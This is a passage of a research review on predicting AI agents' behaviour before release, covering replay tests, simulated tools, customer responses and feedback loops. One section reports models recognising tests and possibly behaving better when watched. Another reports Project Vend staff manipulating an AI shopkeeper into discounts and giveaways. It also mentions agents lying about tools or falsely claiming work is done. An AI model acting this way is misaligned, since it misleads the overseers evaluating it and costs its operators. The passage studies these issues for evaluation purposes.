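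F and S come from the same model in the same test environment, so F/S shows the effect of using old conversations. S and L come from the same model on the same kind of conversation, so S/L shows the effect of the environment. The two errors can partly or fully cancel. For example, if using old conversations doubles a rate and the test environment halves it, the forecast is right by luck.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched deployment perfectly, the worst remaining error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment therefore accounts for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their test generated replies through different software from the live product. They have since corrected this.

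A company can measure the environment error before a release by replaying a system that is already live and comparing the result with its live record. GPT-5.2 produced 37.6 harassing replies per 100,000 in replay and 56.0 live. Given that gap, the replay forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 was probably too low, and the live rate turned out to be 63.4. Forecasts of whether a rate will rise or fall are less affected by this error because they compare two replayed rates, so a bias that affects both models equally cancels out.

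The age of the replayed conversations somewhat affects how well they predict behaviour. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the live rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though changes to the model's standing instructions explain some of that. The researchers conclude that using only the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts than the longer period they used.

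### Simulating the tools

The environment is hardest to reproduce when a model uses tools, because their results depend on files, databases and networks that have changed since the recording. Giving an unreleased model the real tools could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict, so the researchers had a second language model invent the tools' responses.

One test of replay used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of each task, while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses. A single turn in this setting can include many tool calls, so GPT-5.5 had to deal with the results of its own earlier calls, which a shadow run with resets never requires.

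The simulator had four sources of help:

- the original record, so that it could repeat a recorded result when the new model made the same call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

Another instance of GPT-5.4 tested realism by trying to pick the real ending from the real and simulated ones, shown in random order. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time at first and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four sources, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

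That is a large improvement, but the judge was the same model as the simulator and may miss the simulator's mistakes. A simulated response can also look real and be wrong. In the parcel case, a simulator could invent a message that the refund went through when the real payment system would have refused it, and nobody could tell from the wording. Williams and colleagues note that the original record helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path, which is also when a shadow run lacks information.

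Comparing simulated rates of misbehaviour with known rates is a stronger check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved at similar rates to its live runs, just about within the margin of error.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later use of the method on a newer model. In a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. Both figures come from simulation, so they predict an improvement but don't confirm it. The judge chose the simulated ending 42.6% of the time, so it could tell simulated endings from real ones slightly more often than in the earlier experiment.

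### Whether models recognise the replay

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in live use. Replay should reduce this risk because the conversations are real. When asked to sort conversations into real use and tests, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of live conversations as tests, 5.1% of replayed ones, and 98.9% to 100% of conventional evaluations, which often have recognisable features such as exam-style questions. A search of the models' reasoning found remarks about being tested for good behaviour in 0.018% of live conversations and 1.2% to 26.8% of conventional alignment tests. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the live rate.

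Tool use seems to weaken this advantage. In the coding replay, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, against 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives less weight to the comparison with the original traffic because several models produced it. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

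Faulty tools may make a model suspect that it is being tested. A reply to the forum post announcing *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* mentions tool errors and unexpected file changes, in real use as well as in replay. If that is right, shadow runs that answer every tool call with a placeholder are especially likely to raise suspicion.

### Conversations from a different source

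The researchers also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT ran on much older models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. Replaying these conversations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that prediction errors for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming unfinished work is done, were about 37 times as large as those for the other kinds. This is hard to reconcile with the post's average error of 3.6 times across all eight kinds of misalignment, which include these six, unless the two figures use different measures. Larger errors for agents' work are still plausible,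 because WildChat conversations are short and rarely involve tools. About two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages.

### What carries over to a shadow run

These results are good evidence that a model's replies can be informative even when the conversation history is not its own. They also fit the earlier finding in *TurnFlow* that using such histories changed many individual verdicts but had little effect on overall pass rates. Williams and colleagues forecast overall rates, which did not require predicting how any particular conversation would have gone.

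But the replayed conversations came from a model closely related to the one under test. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 probably lead users into similar situations and make similar mistakes, which would help explain why using old conversations caused so little of the forecast error. A human worker's record differs more from what an agent would produce, and contains none of the agent's own mistakes. The WildChat results suggest that forecasts get worse as the source becomes less similar, but WildChat differs in its users and their requests as well as its models, so it can't show how much worse forecasts from human records would be.

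The study also graded replies, not what happened to users afterwards. The results therefore support using a shadow run to estimate how often an agent will break a rule or mislead a customer in a single message, but they provide little evidence of how many cases it will resolve.

Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, though they give no figures. In their error analysis, moving GPT-5.4 from its predecessor's conversations to its own changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5, so a longer simulation had little left to correct. Later turns could matter much more in a support case, where an early refund changes what the agent must do for the rest of the conversation.

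A company replacing one live agent with another is in nearly the same position as OpenAI, because it can replay its old agent on that agent's past conversations and check how closely the test reproduces live behaviour. A company replacing human workers for the first time has no live agent conversations to check against. It can still record the error rates its shadow run predicts and grade the first live cases by the same rules. Comparing the two would give it a measured forecasting error to apply to the next version.

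## How do customers behave differently once they deal with the agent?

A shadow run can't show how customers respond to an agent, because every customer in it is talking to a human. After launch, customers may react to knowing or suspecting that they're dealing with an AI, and to how the agent works, including its speed, tone and questions. Over repeated contacts, they may learn what to expect from it, and some may deliberately exploit it.

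In the parcel case, the agent would have refunded £40 at once, while the human first asked the carrier for a trace. The human's log cannot contain any of these responses to the refund:

| Possible response to the instant refund | What lies behind it | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this a bot? I want to speak to a person." | Suspicion that it is an AI | First message |
| "That was quick, thank you. I'll order it again." | Speed | Same conversation |
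| "I don't want the money, it's a birthday present. Can you send another?" | The agent didn't ask | Same conversation |
| "Did you even check with the carrier?" | The agent skipped a step | Same conversation |
| "This one is late too. Please refund it like last time." | Learning | Next late parcel |
| The parcel turns up and the customer keeps quiet | Learning or exploitation | Days later |
| "Mine never came either", from someone who has the parcel | Exploitation | First contact, or after hearing of the quick refunds |

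Records of workers who gave immediate refunds show only how customers react to a quick refund from a human. Off-policy evaluation assumes that customers would react the same way if an AI gave the refund. Field experiments with live AI agents can test that assumption.

### Knowing that it is an AI

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment that isolated the effect of the AI label by changing only whether a sales chatbot disclosed what it was. More than 6,200 customers received tightly structured phone calls offering a loan renewal, made at random by chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't disclose their identity sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed its identity before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

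Customers also judged the disclosed chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was as competent as the undisclosed one. This reaction appears within a single call and was weaker when the disclosure came late. It was also weaker among customers who had used AI before, so the 2019 figure may overstate the reaction of today's customers, who have had much more contact with AI.

In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers about generative AI in customer service, half said the technology made their interactions easier, but 87% said it was essential that companies also offer access to a human. These are stated opinions, so they don't show how many customers would ask for a human during a conversation that was going well.

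### Promises made to an AI

Debt collection is a harder test than selling an attractive loan, because the caller wants people to do something they would rather avoid. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender whose AI callers had a voice that people easily recognised as synthetic. The main experiment included 147,424 borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time. Half of them, chosen at random, received calls from the AI on days 2 to 5 after the due date and from humans after that, while the other half dealt only with humans.

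By day 5, the AI group had repaid 38.9% of the overdue money and the human group 51.0%. Humans also called more often, so the researchers compared the first call each borrower answered on the first day of calling.

| First answered call | AI caller | Human caller |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower promised to repay | 44.2% | 65.0% |
| Repaid the same day after promising | 34.4% | 53.9% |
| Repaid the same day without promising | 21.7% | 27.9% |
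| Repaid the same day, all borrowers | 27.3% | 44.8% |

Borrowers were less likely to promise payment to the AI than to a human caller, and those who did were less likely to keep the promise that day. Promises to the AI should have brought in money sooner, because the AI counted only promises to pay the same day, while human callers also counted promises to pay by the end of the next day.

Most of the gap arose after the call. If 65% of borrowers had promised the AI they would repay, and the AI group's repayment rates for those who promised and those who didn't had stayed the same, about 30% would have repaid that day. That is only slightly above the actual 27.3% and well below the 44.8% for human callers. A reviewer who graded transcripts by whether the caller obtained a promise would miss most of the AI's shortfall.

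The comparison of promises is imperfect because borrowers chose whether to promise, so those who promised the AI may have differed from those who promised a human. The AI also recorded some promises that borrowers never made, including 16 of the 100 that a research assistant checked. Removing such errors would raise the AI's rate of kept promises only from 34% to about 37%, assuming those borrowers repaid at the same rate as others who made no promise.

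The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the AI label from the effect of how the AI behaved. The AI followed a script, and its calls averaged 28 seconds, compared with 47 for human callers. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may feel less obliged to a machine, but also that the AI was less able to engage them or handle complicated situations. Borrowers were about equally likely to hang up on either within 10 seconds, so they weren't simply refusing to talk to a machine. The cases date from 2021 and 2022, and a current voice agent could hold a far better conversation.

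People can also keep agreements with an AI. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains in a single round by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. When players could exchange messages with an AI partner, they cooperated at least as much as with a human, and a single exchange was enough. According to the study, this was because they could agree on a rule and the AI then acted as it had said it would. Unlike the late borrowers, these players could gain by continuing to cooperate.

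### How the agent works

A 2024 experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, tested an agent that handled real customer-service chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 647 workers and 680,676 chats. For 17 days, 302 workers supervised the agent on standard problems, which made up about 6% of chats, and handled the rest themselves. The other 345 workers handled all their chats themselves.

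On the standard problems, chats became about 15% shorter, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within a week rose by 2.3 percentage points. This increase was not statistically significant in the main analysis but was in a version using hourly data, so the agent may have solved slightly fewer problems.

The researchers also matched each of the agent's 11,069 chats with a similar chat that a worker in the other group handled alone. The table shows the differences, with the paper's logarithmic figures for length converted to percentages.

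| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Length | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human took over | 35.0% | −48% | No clear difference | −0.86 |
| Software passed on a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +21% | No clear difference | −0.01 |
| The worker chose to take over | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (may be chance) | −0.52 |
| Software detected a frustrated or doubtful customer and called the worker | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

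Well over half of the overall drop in ratings came from chats that no human had to take over. A company that judged a shadow run by whether the agent's answers were correct might have expected these chats to be the best ones. Wang and colleagues think ratings fell because of how the agent communicated, since about as many problems stayed solved. But these customers dealt only with an AI, so dislike of the AI itself could also explain the lower ratings.

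The customers in the second row also started with the agent, but their ratings matched those of customers who had a human throughout. This is evidence against a simple dislike of AI, because starting with an AI doesn't always lower the rating, at least if a human finishes the job.

The figures for frustrated customers are harder to interpret. Software picked out those chats because the customer had become unhappy, but the matched human chats did not have to meet that condition, so part of the difference may reflect which customers were selected. The handover may also have gone badly. It tended to come late in the chat, and the workers who took over wrote fewer messages and looked less actively for a solution than those who took over other chats. A shadow run never tests such a handover, because the human has the case from the beginning.

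The experiment also found a benefit that a shadow run would have missed, because an agent in a shadow run doesn't take over any of the workers' tasks. Customers rated workers who supervised the agent 0.09 points higher than other workers on the chats they still handled alone. The supervising workers switched away from these customers less often, probably because the agent had taken over some of their other work. Across all chats, the agent had no clear effect on ratings.

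### Benefits that depend on the customer's answers

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment on job interviews that shows how large a benefit shadow testing can miss. A recruitment firm randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

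According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than human ones, and 18% more applicants started work and stayed at least a month. These are relative increases among the 53,660 applicants who had no choice of interviewer. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

A shadow run could not have found this, because the applicants would have answered only the human's questions. In a later version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel describe the AI as a technology for collecting information. AI support agents may have a similar advantage if they ask better questions than workers do.

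Applicants seem to have accepted the AI. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), they rated the interview and the recruiter about as highly whether the AI or a human interviewed them. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants given a choice picked the AI, although applicants found it significantly less natural. Technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI's interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from them.

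Applicants could also book an AI interview sooner, which may have appealed to those who chose it. The experiment measures the combined effect of the AI's identity, its questions and its availability. It covers one provider and one type of job, and applicants had a strong reason to cooperate with any interviewer.

Generative AI can also raise sales. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments at an online retailer, involving millions of users and products, that tested generative AI in seven areas, including customer service. The effect on sales ranged from no detectable change to an increase of 16.3%.

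### What customers learn over weeks and months

The debt experiment followed borrowers for a year. Humans took over every remaining case in the AI group on day 6 and closed most of the repayment gap, but the AI group was still about 0.7 percentage points behind a year later. Borrowers in the AI group were also more likely to miss later payments. For the next monthly payment, 62.7% of them were late, compared with 60.4% of those who had dealt only with humans. For the twelfth, the figures were 50.5% and 49.2%.

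Choi and colleagues interpret this as alienation from the company. Borrowers may instead have learned that a late payment brought a few days of calls that were easy to ignore. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in the later months because, under the lender's rules, a borrower who fell behind again usually got the same type of first caller as before. Renewed AI calls can't explain the gap in the next payment, since calls about that payment began only after the borrower was late.

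Choi and colleagues also checked whether any weak start does lasting harm. Borrowers whom a human first called at a weekend repaid less at first but caught up within days, and those whose first caller was an inexperienced human also caught up. That suggests the lasting harm is specific to AI. But these human callers were still much more effective than the AI, so the researchers can't rule out that equally ineffective humans would have done the same damage.

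Customers can also learn to like what an agent does. The closest match to the parcel case is an experiment in *When AI Decides* (Fang, Yuan and Zhang) with nearly a million customers of an online retailer. An AI offered some of them a partial refund and let them keep the product, while the others had to return it for a full refund. The AI's offers increased total refunds, but they lowered processing costs and customers bought more afterwards, so the policy raised profit overall.

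The same customers also showed signs of strategic behaviour. A company that looked only at the first refund would have seen its cost but missed the later purchases and the attempts to take advantage. The experiment changed both the refund's terms and who decided it, so human workers making the same offer might have had a similar effect.

### Talking an agent into discounts

Project Vend documents customers deliberately exploiting an AI agent over many months. Anthropic, an AI company, and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, had the language model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The customers were Anthropic staff, who started trying to make it misbehave as soon as they could talk to it.

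Customers talked the agent into many discount codes, and some then used these codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if 99% of customers were staff, the agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes. Within days it was offering them again, and the shop lost money.

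Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the agent running the shop had newer models, better tools and a second AI agent as its boss. It also had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. After the boss arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each costing the shop the full price of a sale. The boss refused more than a hundred requests for leniency towards customers and approved about eight times as many.

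The shop began to make money, but that doesn't show how much harder it had become to exploit. Anthropic says its staff were tiring of asking for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. One persuaded the agent, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the new boss. The agent then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price. The models, the rules and the customers' interest in deals all changed at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

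When attempts by staff slowed, Anthropic let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* try. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that people in the newsroom quickly manipulated the agent. These customers knew they were dealing with an AI and had been invited to test it, so Project Vend shows how exploitation develops but not how often ordinary customers would try it. Andon Labs has since begun serving the public, opening the San Francisco store in April 2026. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project has grown into AI-run shops and cafés.

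A shadow run of the office shop would have revealed some of this weakness. If a customer had asked a human shopkeeper for a discount, the log might have shown the agent proposing to grant it. But few people ask a human colleague for a free tungsten cube, and those who do usually stop when refused. The log would therefore miss the requests that people make only of an AI, as well as the second and third requests they make after the first one works.

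### False claims for refunds

Some customers exploit automated decisions for money. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026), Zhang, He and colleagues interviewed 29 people who sold on Chinese shopping platforms or worked for them. The interviewees described buyers who used AI to fake photographs of mouldy fruit or cracked shoes. One merchant found that a buyer had used the same doctored picture to claim compensation from four shops.

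Several of the weaknesses were rules that a buyer could discover by trial and error. A platform worker said that claims of up to 20 yuan, roughly £2, were basically approved without question. A merchant said that an ordinary account's first few refund requests went straight through. Another described a system that refunded buyers immediately based on a simple description. A buyer can make a first false claim in a single conversation but needs several conversations to find the limits.

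False claims also succeeded with human staff. Staff sometimes asked for a video or a photograph from another angle, which is harder to fake, but buyers often refused, and some merchants paid because arguing would have cost more than the product. The interviews show that these methods exist but not how common they are. They also can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of generous refund policies, which would attract false claims whether an agent or a person handled them.

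In the parcel case, the human's request for a trace helps locate the parcel and gives the company a chance to catch a customer who has already received it. Customers who expect that check have less reason to lie. Everyone in the human's log wrote in while the check was in place. An agent that refunds without it may receive different claims from the same customers, even if the number of people writing in doesn't change.

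## Which feedback loops start only when the agent's actions take effect?

Suppose a company receives 100 invalid refund claims a week, such as claims from customers whose parcels did arrive. Human workers pay 5% of them. In a shadow run on the same claims, the agent proposes to pay 20%, so the company expects to pay 20 invalid claims a week instead of 5. But those claims were filed while human workers were deciding them. Once the agent is live, an invalid claim is four times as likely to be paid, and people find out. If invalid claims grow in proportion to the chance of payment, 400 arrive each week and the agent pays 80. Its error rate is still 20%, but the company loses four times as much as it expected.

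The size of this loop depends on how strongly claimants respond, which a shadow run cannot measure. If claims grew only with the square root of the chance of payment, 200 would arrive and the agent would pay 40. The loop can also reduce claims. If claims were proportional to the chance of payment, an agent that paid 2.5% of invalid claims would halve their number and pay about one a week, but the estimate from a shadow run would be two or three. Shadow results therefore tend to understate the cost of lenient agents and overstate the cost of strict ones.

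These figures are invented. Chinese merchants have described buyers who test the limits of automatic refunds, but their accounts don't show how fast false claims multiply. There is little evidence on this for language-model agents.

### Cases that depend on the rule

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of such loops. It defines a prediction as performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

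Write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises when a company uses rule θ, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the loss that rule θ incurs on a case Z. Let H be the human workers' rule and A the agent's. There are then two different losses for the same agent:

- Shadow run: the average of ℓ(Z; A) over cases from D(H)
- Live agent: the average of ℓ(Z; A) over cases from D(A)

Perdomo and colleagues call the live loss the performative risk. The shadow loss is an example of their decoupled performative risk, because one rule produces the cases and another decides them. The table gives both losses for the refund example, assuming 900 valid claims also arrive each week.

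| Cases arise under | Choices scored | Invalid claims | Invalid claims paid | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 100 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Human | Agent (shadow run) | 100 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Agent | Agent (live) | 400 | 80 | 6.2% |

The loss in this framework is an average per case, so it reflects the changed mix of claims but not their number. Between the shadow run and live use, the average roughly triples, while the total quadruples because the number of claims also rises from 1,000 to 1,300.

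The paper's definitions also imply that the gap between the two averages is at most L × ε × the distance between the human's rule and the agent's. Here ε is the most that the distribution of cases can shift per unit of change in the rule, and L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in a case. Disagreements in a shadow run give some idea of the distance between the two rules, but not of ε, because every case comes from D(H).

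*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a way to detect, before anyone trains or deploys a model, whether its predictions would change outcomes. The method relies on interventions during data collection, and an ordinary shadow run doesn't include any.

### Retraining on the new cases

A company that sees its cases change will usually retrain the agent on the new ones, and the retrained agent then changes the cases again. Perdomo and colleagues call a rule stable if it is the best rule for the cases it brings about, so that retraining on those cases returns the same rule. A rule is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. A stable rule may not be optimal, because retraining takes the current cases as given, while finding an optimal rule also requires accounting for how the rule will change the cases.

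Their coin-toss example shows the difference. With invented numbers, suppose an event has a 70% chance before anyone forecasts it, and each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the true chance. A forecast of 70% raises the chance to 74%. A new forecast of 74% raises it to 74.8%, and further retraining settles at 75%, where the forecast equals the true chance. But a forecast of about 83% has a lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though the true chance is then only about 77%. The higher forecast makes the event more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

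Retraining settles down in this way if ε, the strength of customers' response to the rule, is small enough. Let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss and β a limit on how sharply its slope changes as the rule or the cases change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining always converges to a single stable rule. At 0.5, for example, the distance at least halves each round. Perdomo and colleagues prove that convergence can fail if εβ/γ is 1 or more, or if the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness.

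In one toy example, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so repeated retraining switches the forecast between 1 and 0 forever. A refund policy could behave similarly. If the company checks every claim, people stop making false ones, and the checks look like a waste of money in its data. If the company then drops the checks, false claims return.

Even when retraining converges, the stable rule may be poor. Under the paper's assumptions, its distance from an optimal rule is at most 2Lε/γ, which is small only if customers respond weakly or the loss is strongly curved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses that stable rules can be far from optimal.

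Perdomo and colleagues tested repeated retraining on real credit records for 18,357 people. They used a formula to simulate applicants changing features, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the simulated applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. The paper's convergence theorem doesn't cover the training of large language models, because their loss functions lack the required curvature.

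You can learn which cases a new rule attracts only by deploying it, so collecting more data doesn't replace deployment. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

The framework assumes that a rule produces the same distribution of cases whenever a company deploys it, but real claimants need time to discover that an agent is lenient. In its first week, the agent might still receive about 100 invalid claims, and the live results would appear to confirm the shadow run. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that feedback effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

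### How a harmful predictor can keep looking accurate

Companies often monitor a live system by checking whether its predictions come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead. In its hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those likely to survive six months, and it predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited most.

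With invented numbers, suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with treatment and 20% without. The new policy would lower overall six-month survival from 50% to 40%.

The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, nevertheless rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the difference in survival between the two groups has grown. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half.

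Accuracy can also fall because a policy works. If doctors give effective preventive drugs to the patients at highest risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have heart attacks, and the model's ranking of patients by risk looks worse. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw a policy that was saving lives. The table shows what a change in AUC means in the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse.

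| Who gets treatment under the new policy | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do badly | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do badly | No one | Harm | Benefit |

These results hold under strict conditions. The model divides patients into two groups by a single yes-or-no feature. Before deployment, doctors treated everyone or no one, and afterwards they treat only one of the groups. The proportion of patients in each group stays the same. Since only one group's treatment changes, a change in AUC shows whether that group is doing better or worse. The table would not apply to the refund example, because the mix of claims changes.

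In this setting, a high AUC on past data does not guarantee that the policy will help. In some simulations, harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check, which compares predicted chances with actual frequencies, would reveal a change. The model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a calibrated model stays calibrated after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Stable calibration after deployment is therefore a sign that the model has been useless for deciding treatment.

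Retraining would remove this warning. A model fitted to the new records would correctly predict 20% survival, the hospital would keep withholding treatment from the same patients, and the predictions would stay accurate while the policy harmed those patients. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions are always achievable, however much they influence events, but shows that they are often undesirable.

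The records can also fail to show later improvements in treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the model puts stem-cell transplant patients below that level, none of them receives ECMO, and the hospital's records would not show it if the technology improved enough to save them.

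A support agent could create the same loop by predicting which complaints it can resolve and giving up on the others, which then stay unresolved. Its training data could also become misleading. If the agent immediately refunds a customer who reports a missing parcel, nobody asks the carrier to trace it, so a customer who made a false claim is recorded as satisfied. An agent trained on those records would learn to give refunds even more readily.

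*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes this type of loop in language-model systems that learn from their own use, where each version shapes the data used to train the next. It also notes that research on performative prediction has mostly focused on predictive performance and convergence. The medical examples are also hypothetical, so they show how such a loop could arise in customer service but don't indicate how often it does.

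### Stock, appointment slots and budgets

In a shadow run, an agent can promise the same thing many times because its promises don't use anything up. If a depot has ten delivery slots on Friday, the agent may offer Friday to 30 customers, whereas a live agent would run out of slots after ten. Each of the 30 offers looks possible as long as the human workers have left one slot free.

*Off-Policy Learning with Limited Supply* (Tanaka, Narita and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three coupons, each of a different type, and three customers who arrive in random order. The table shows the expected value to the company of giving each coupon to each customer.

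| Customer | 30% off | 50% off | 70% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 250 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 280 | 120 |
| 3 | 60 | 100 | 70 |

The 50% coupon is the best choice for every customer. An agent that always chose it would therefore score 250 + 280 + 100 = 630 in a test that evaluated each case separately. In live use, that coupon is gone once the first customer receives it. If the agent gives each customer the most valuable coupon left, the company earns 420 on average. The best allocation gives the 70% coupon to customer 1, the 50% coupon to customer 2 and the 30% coupon to customer 3, for a total of 540.

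Standard methods for learning from recorded decisions assume unlimited supply, so they lead to the 420 policy. Tanaka and colleagues instead compare each customer's value for a coupon with the average customer's, which produces the best allocation in this example. A reviewer who judges each case separately would penalize this allocation for withholding the 50% coupon from customer 1.

Capacity that becomes available again, such as a technician's time, creates a similar link between cases. *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems* (2025) treats this link as interference, meaning that one person's treatment affects another's outcome.

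Interference can distort even a live experiment. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) reports a test at the accommodation site Airbnb that raised guests' fees on only some listings. Interference accounted for at least 32.6% of the estimated effect, probably because some guests switched from the more expensive listings to the cheaper ones, which widened the difference between the two groups. The experiment did not involve an AI agent.

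### Work passed to human colleagues

A live agent passes some cases to human staff, as the agent at Taobao did with most of its chats. A shadow run doesn't hand over any cases, so it can't show how long customers would wait for a handover.

Waiting times can rise much faster than workload. Suppose a specialist can finish 100 cases a week and receives 80. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and handling times, a case takes an average of 1/(100 − 80), or one-twentieth, of a week to complete, including the wait. If the agent's handovers raise that to 95 cases a week, the average becomes one-fifth of a week, four times as long, although the workload has grown by less than a fifth. Some customers may write again while they wait, which adds more work.

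*Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in programmes where staff contact patients who stop taking their medicine. With a fixed number of staff, the average benefit falls once enrolment passes a certain level, so a service that works well in a small trial can work less well at full scale. Similarly, a small live trial of an agent may send human colleagues too few cases for a queue to form.

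An agent can also free up workers' time. In the Taobao experiment, Wang and colleagues found that chats became 3.2% shorter overall, and even the chats that workers handled without the agent became 1.8% shorter.

The researchers suggest that workers made less effort with frustrated customers because they thought these chats were beyond repair. They also warn that staff who only supervised agents might become emotionally exhausted and lose their skills, although the experiment did not test this. Since the agent could handle only a small share of chats, the results can't show how a team would cope if the agent handled most of them.

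### Notes that the agent reads later

Many agents save notes on past cases and consult them in new ones. In a shadow run with resets, the agent reads case notes written by human workers, but a live agent reads its own notes, including any mistakes in them. If it wrongly notes that a customer confirmed delivery, it may refuse to help when that customer next writes about the missing parcel.

More direct evidence of this loop in language-model agents comes from benchmarks rather than live customer service. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three agents that looked up similar past tasks before starting a new one. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. Each agent started with a small set of examples, and the researchers varied which of its own attempts were added to that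 set.

| Attempts added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

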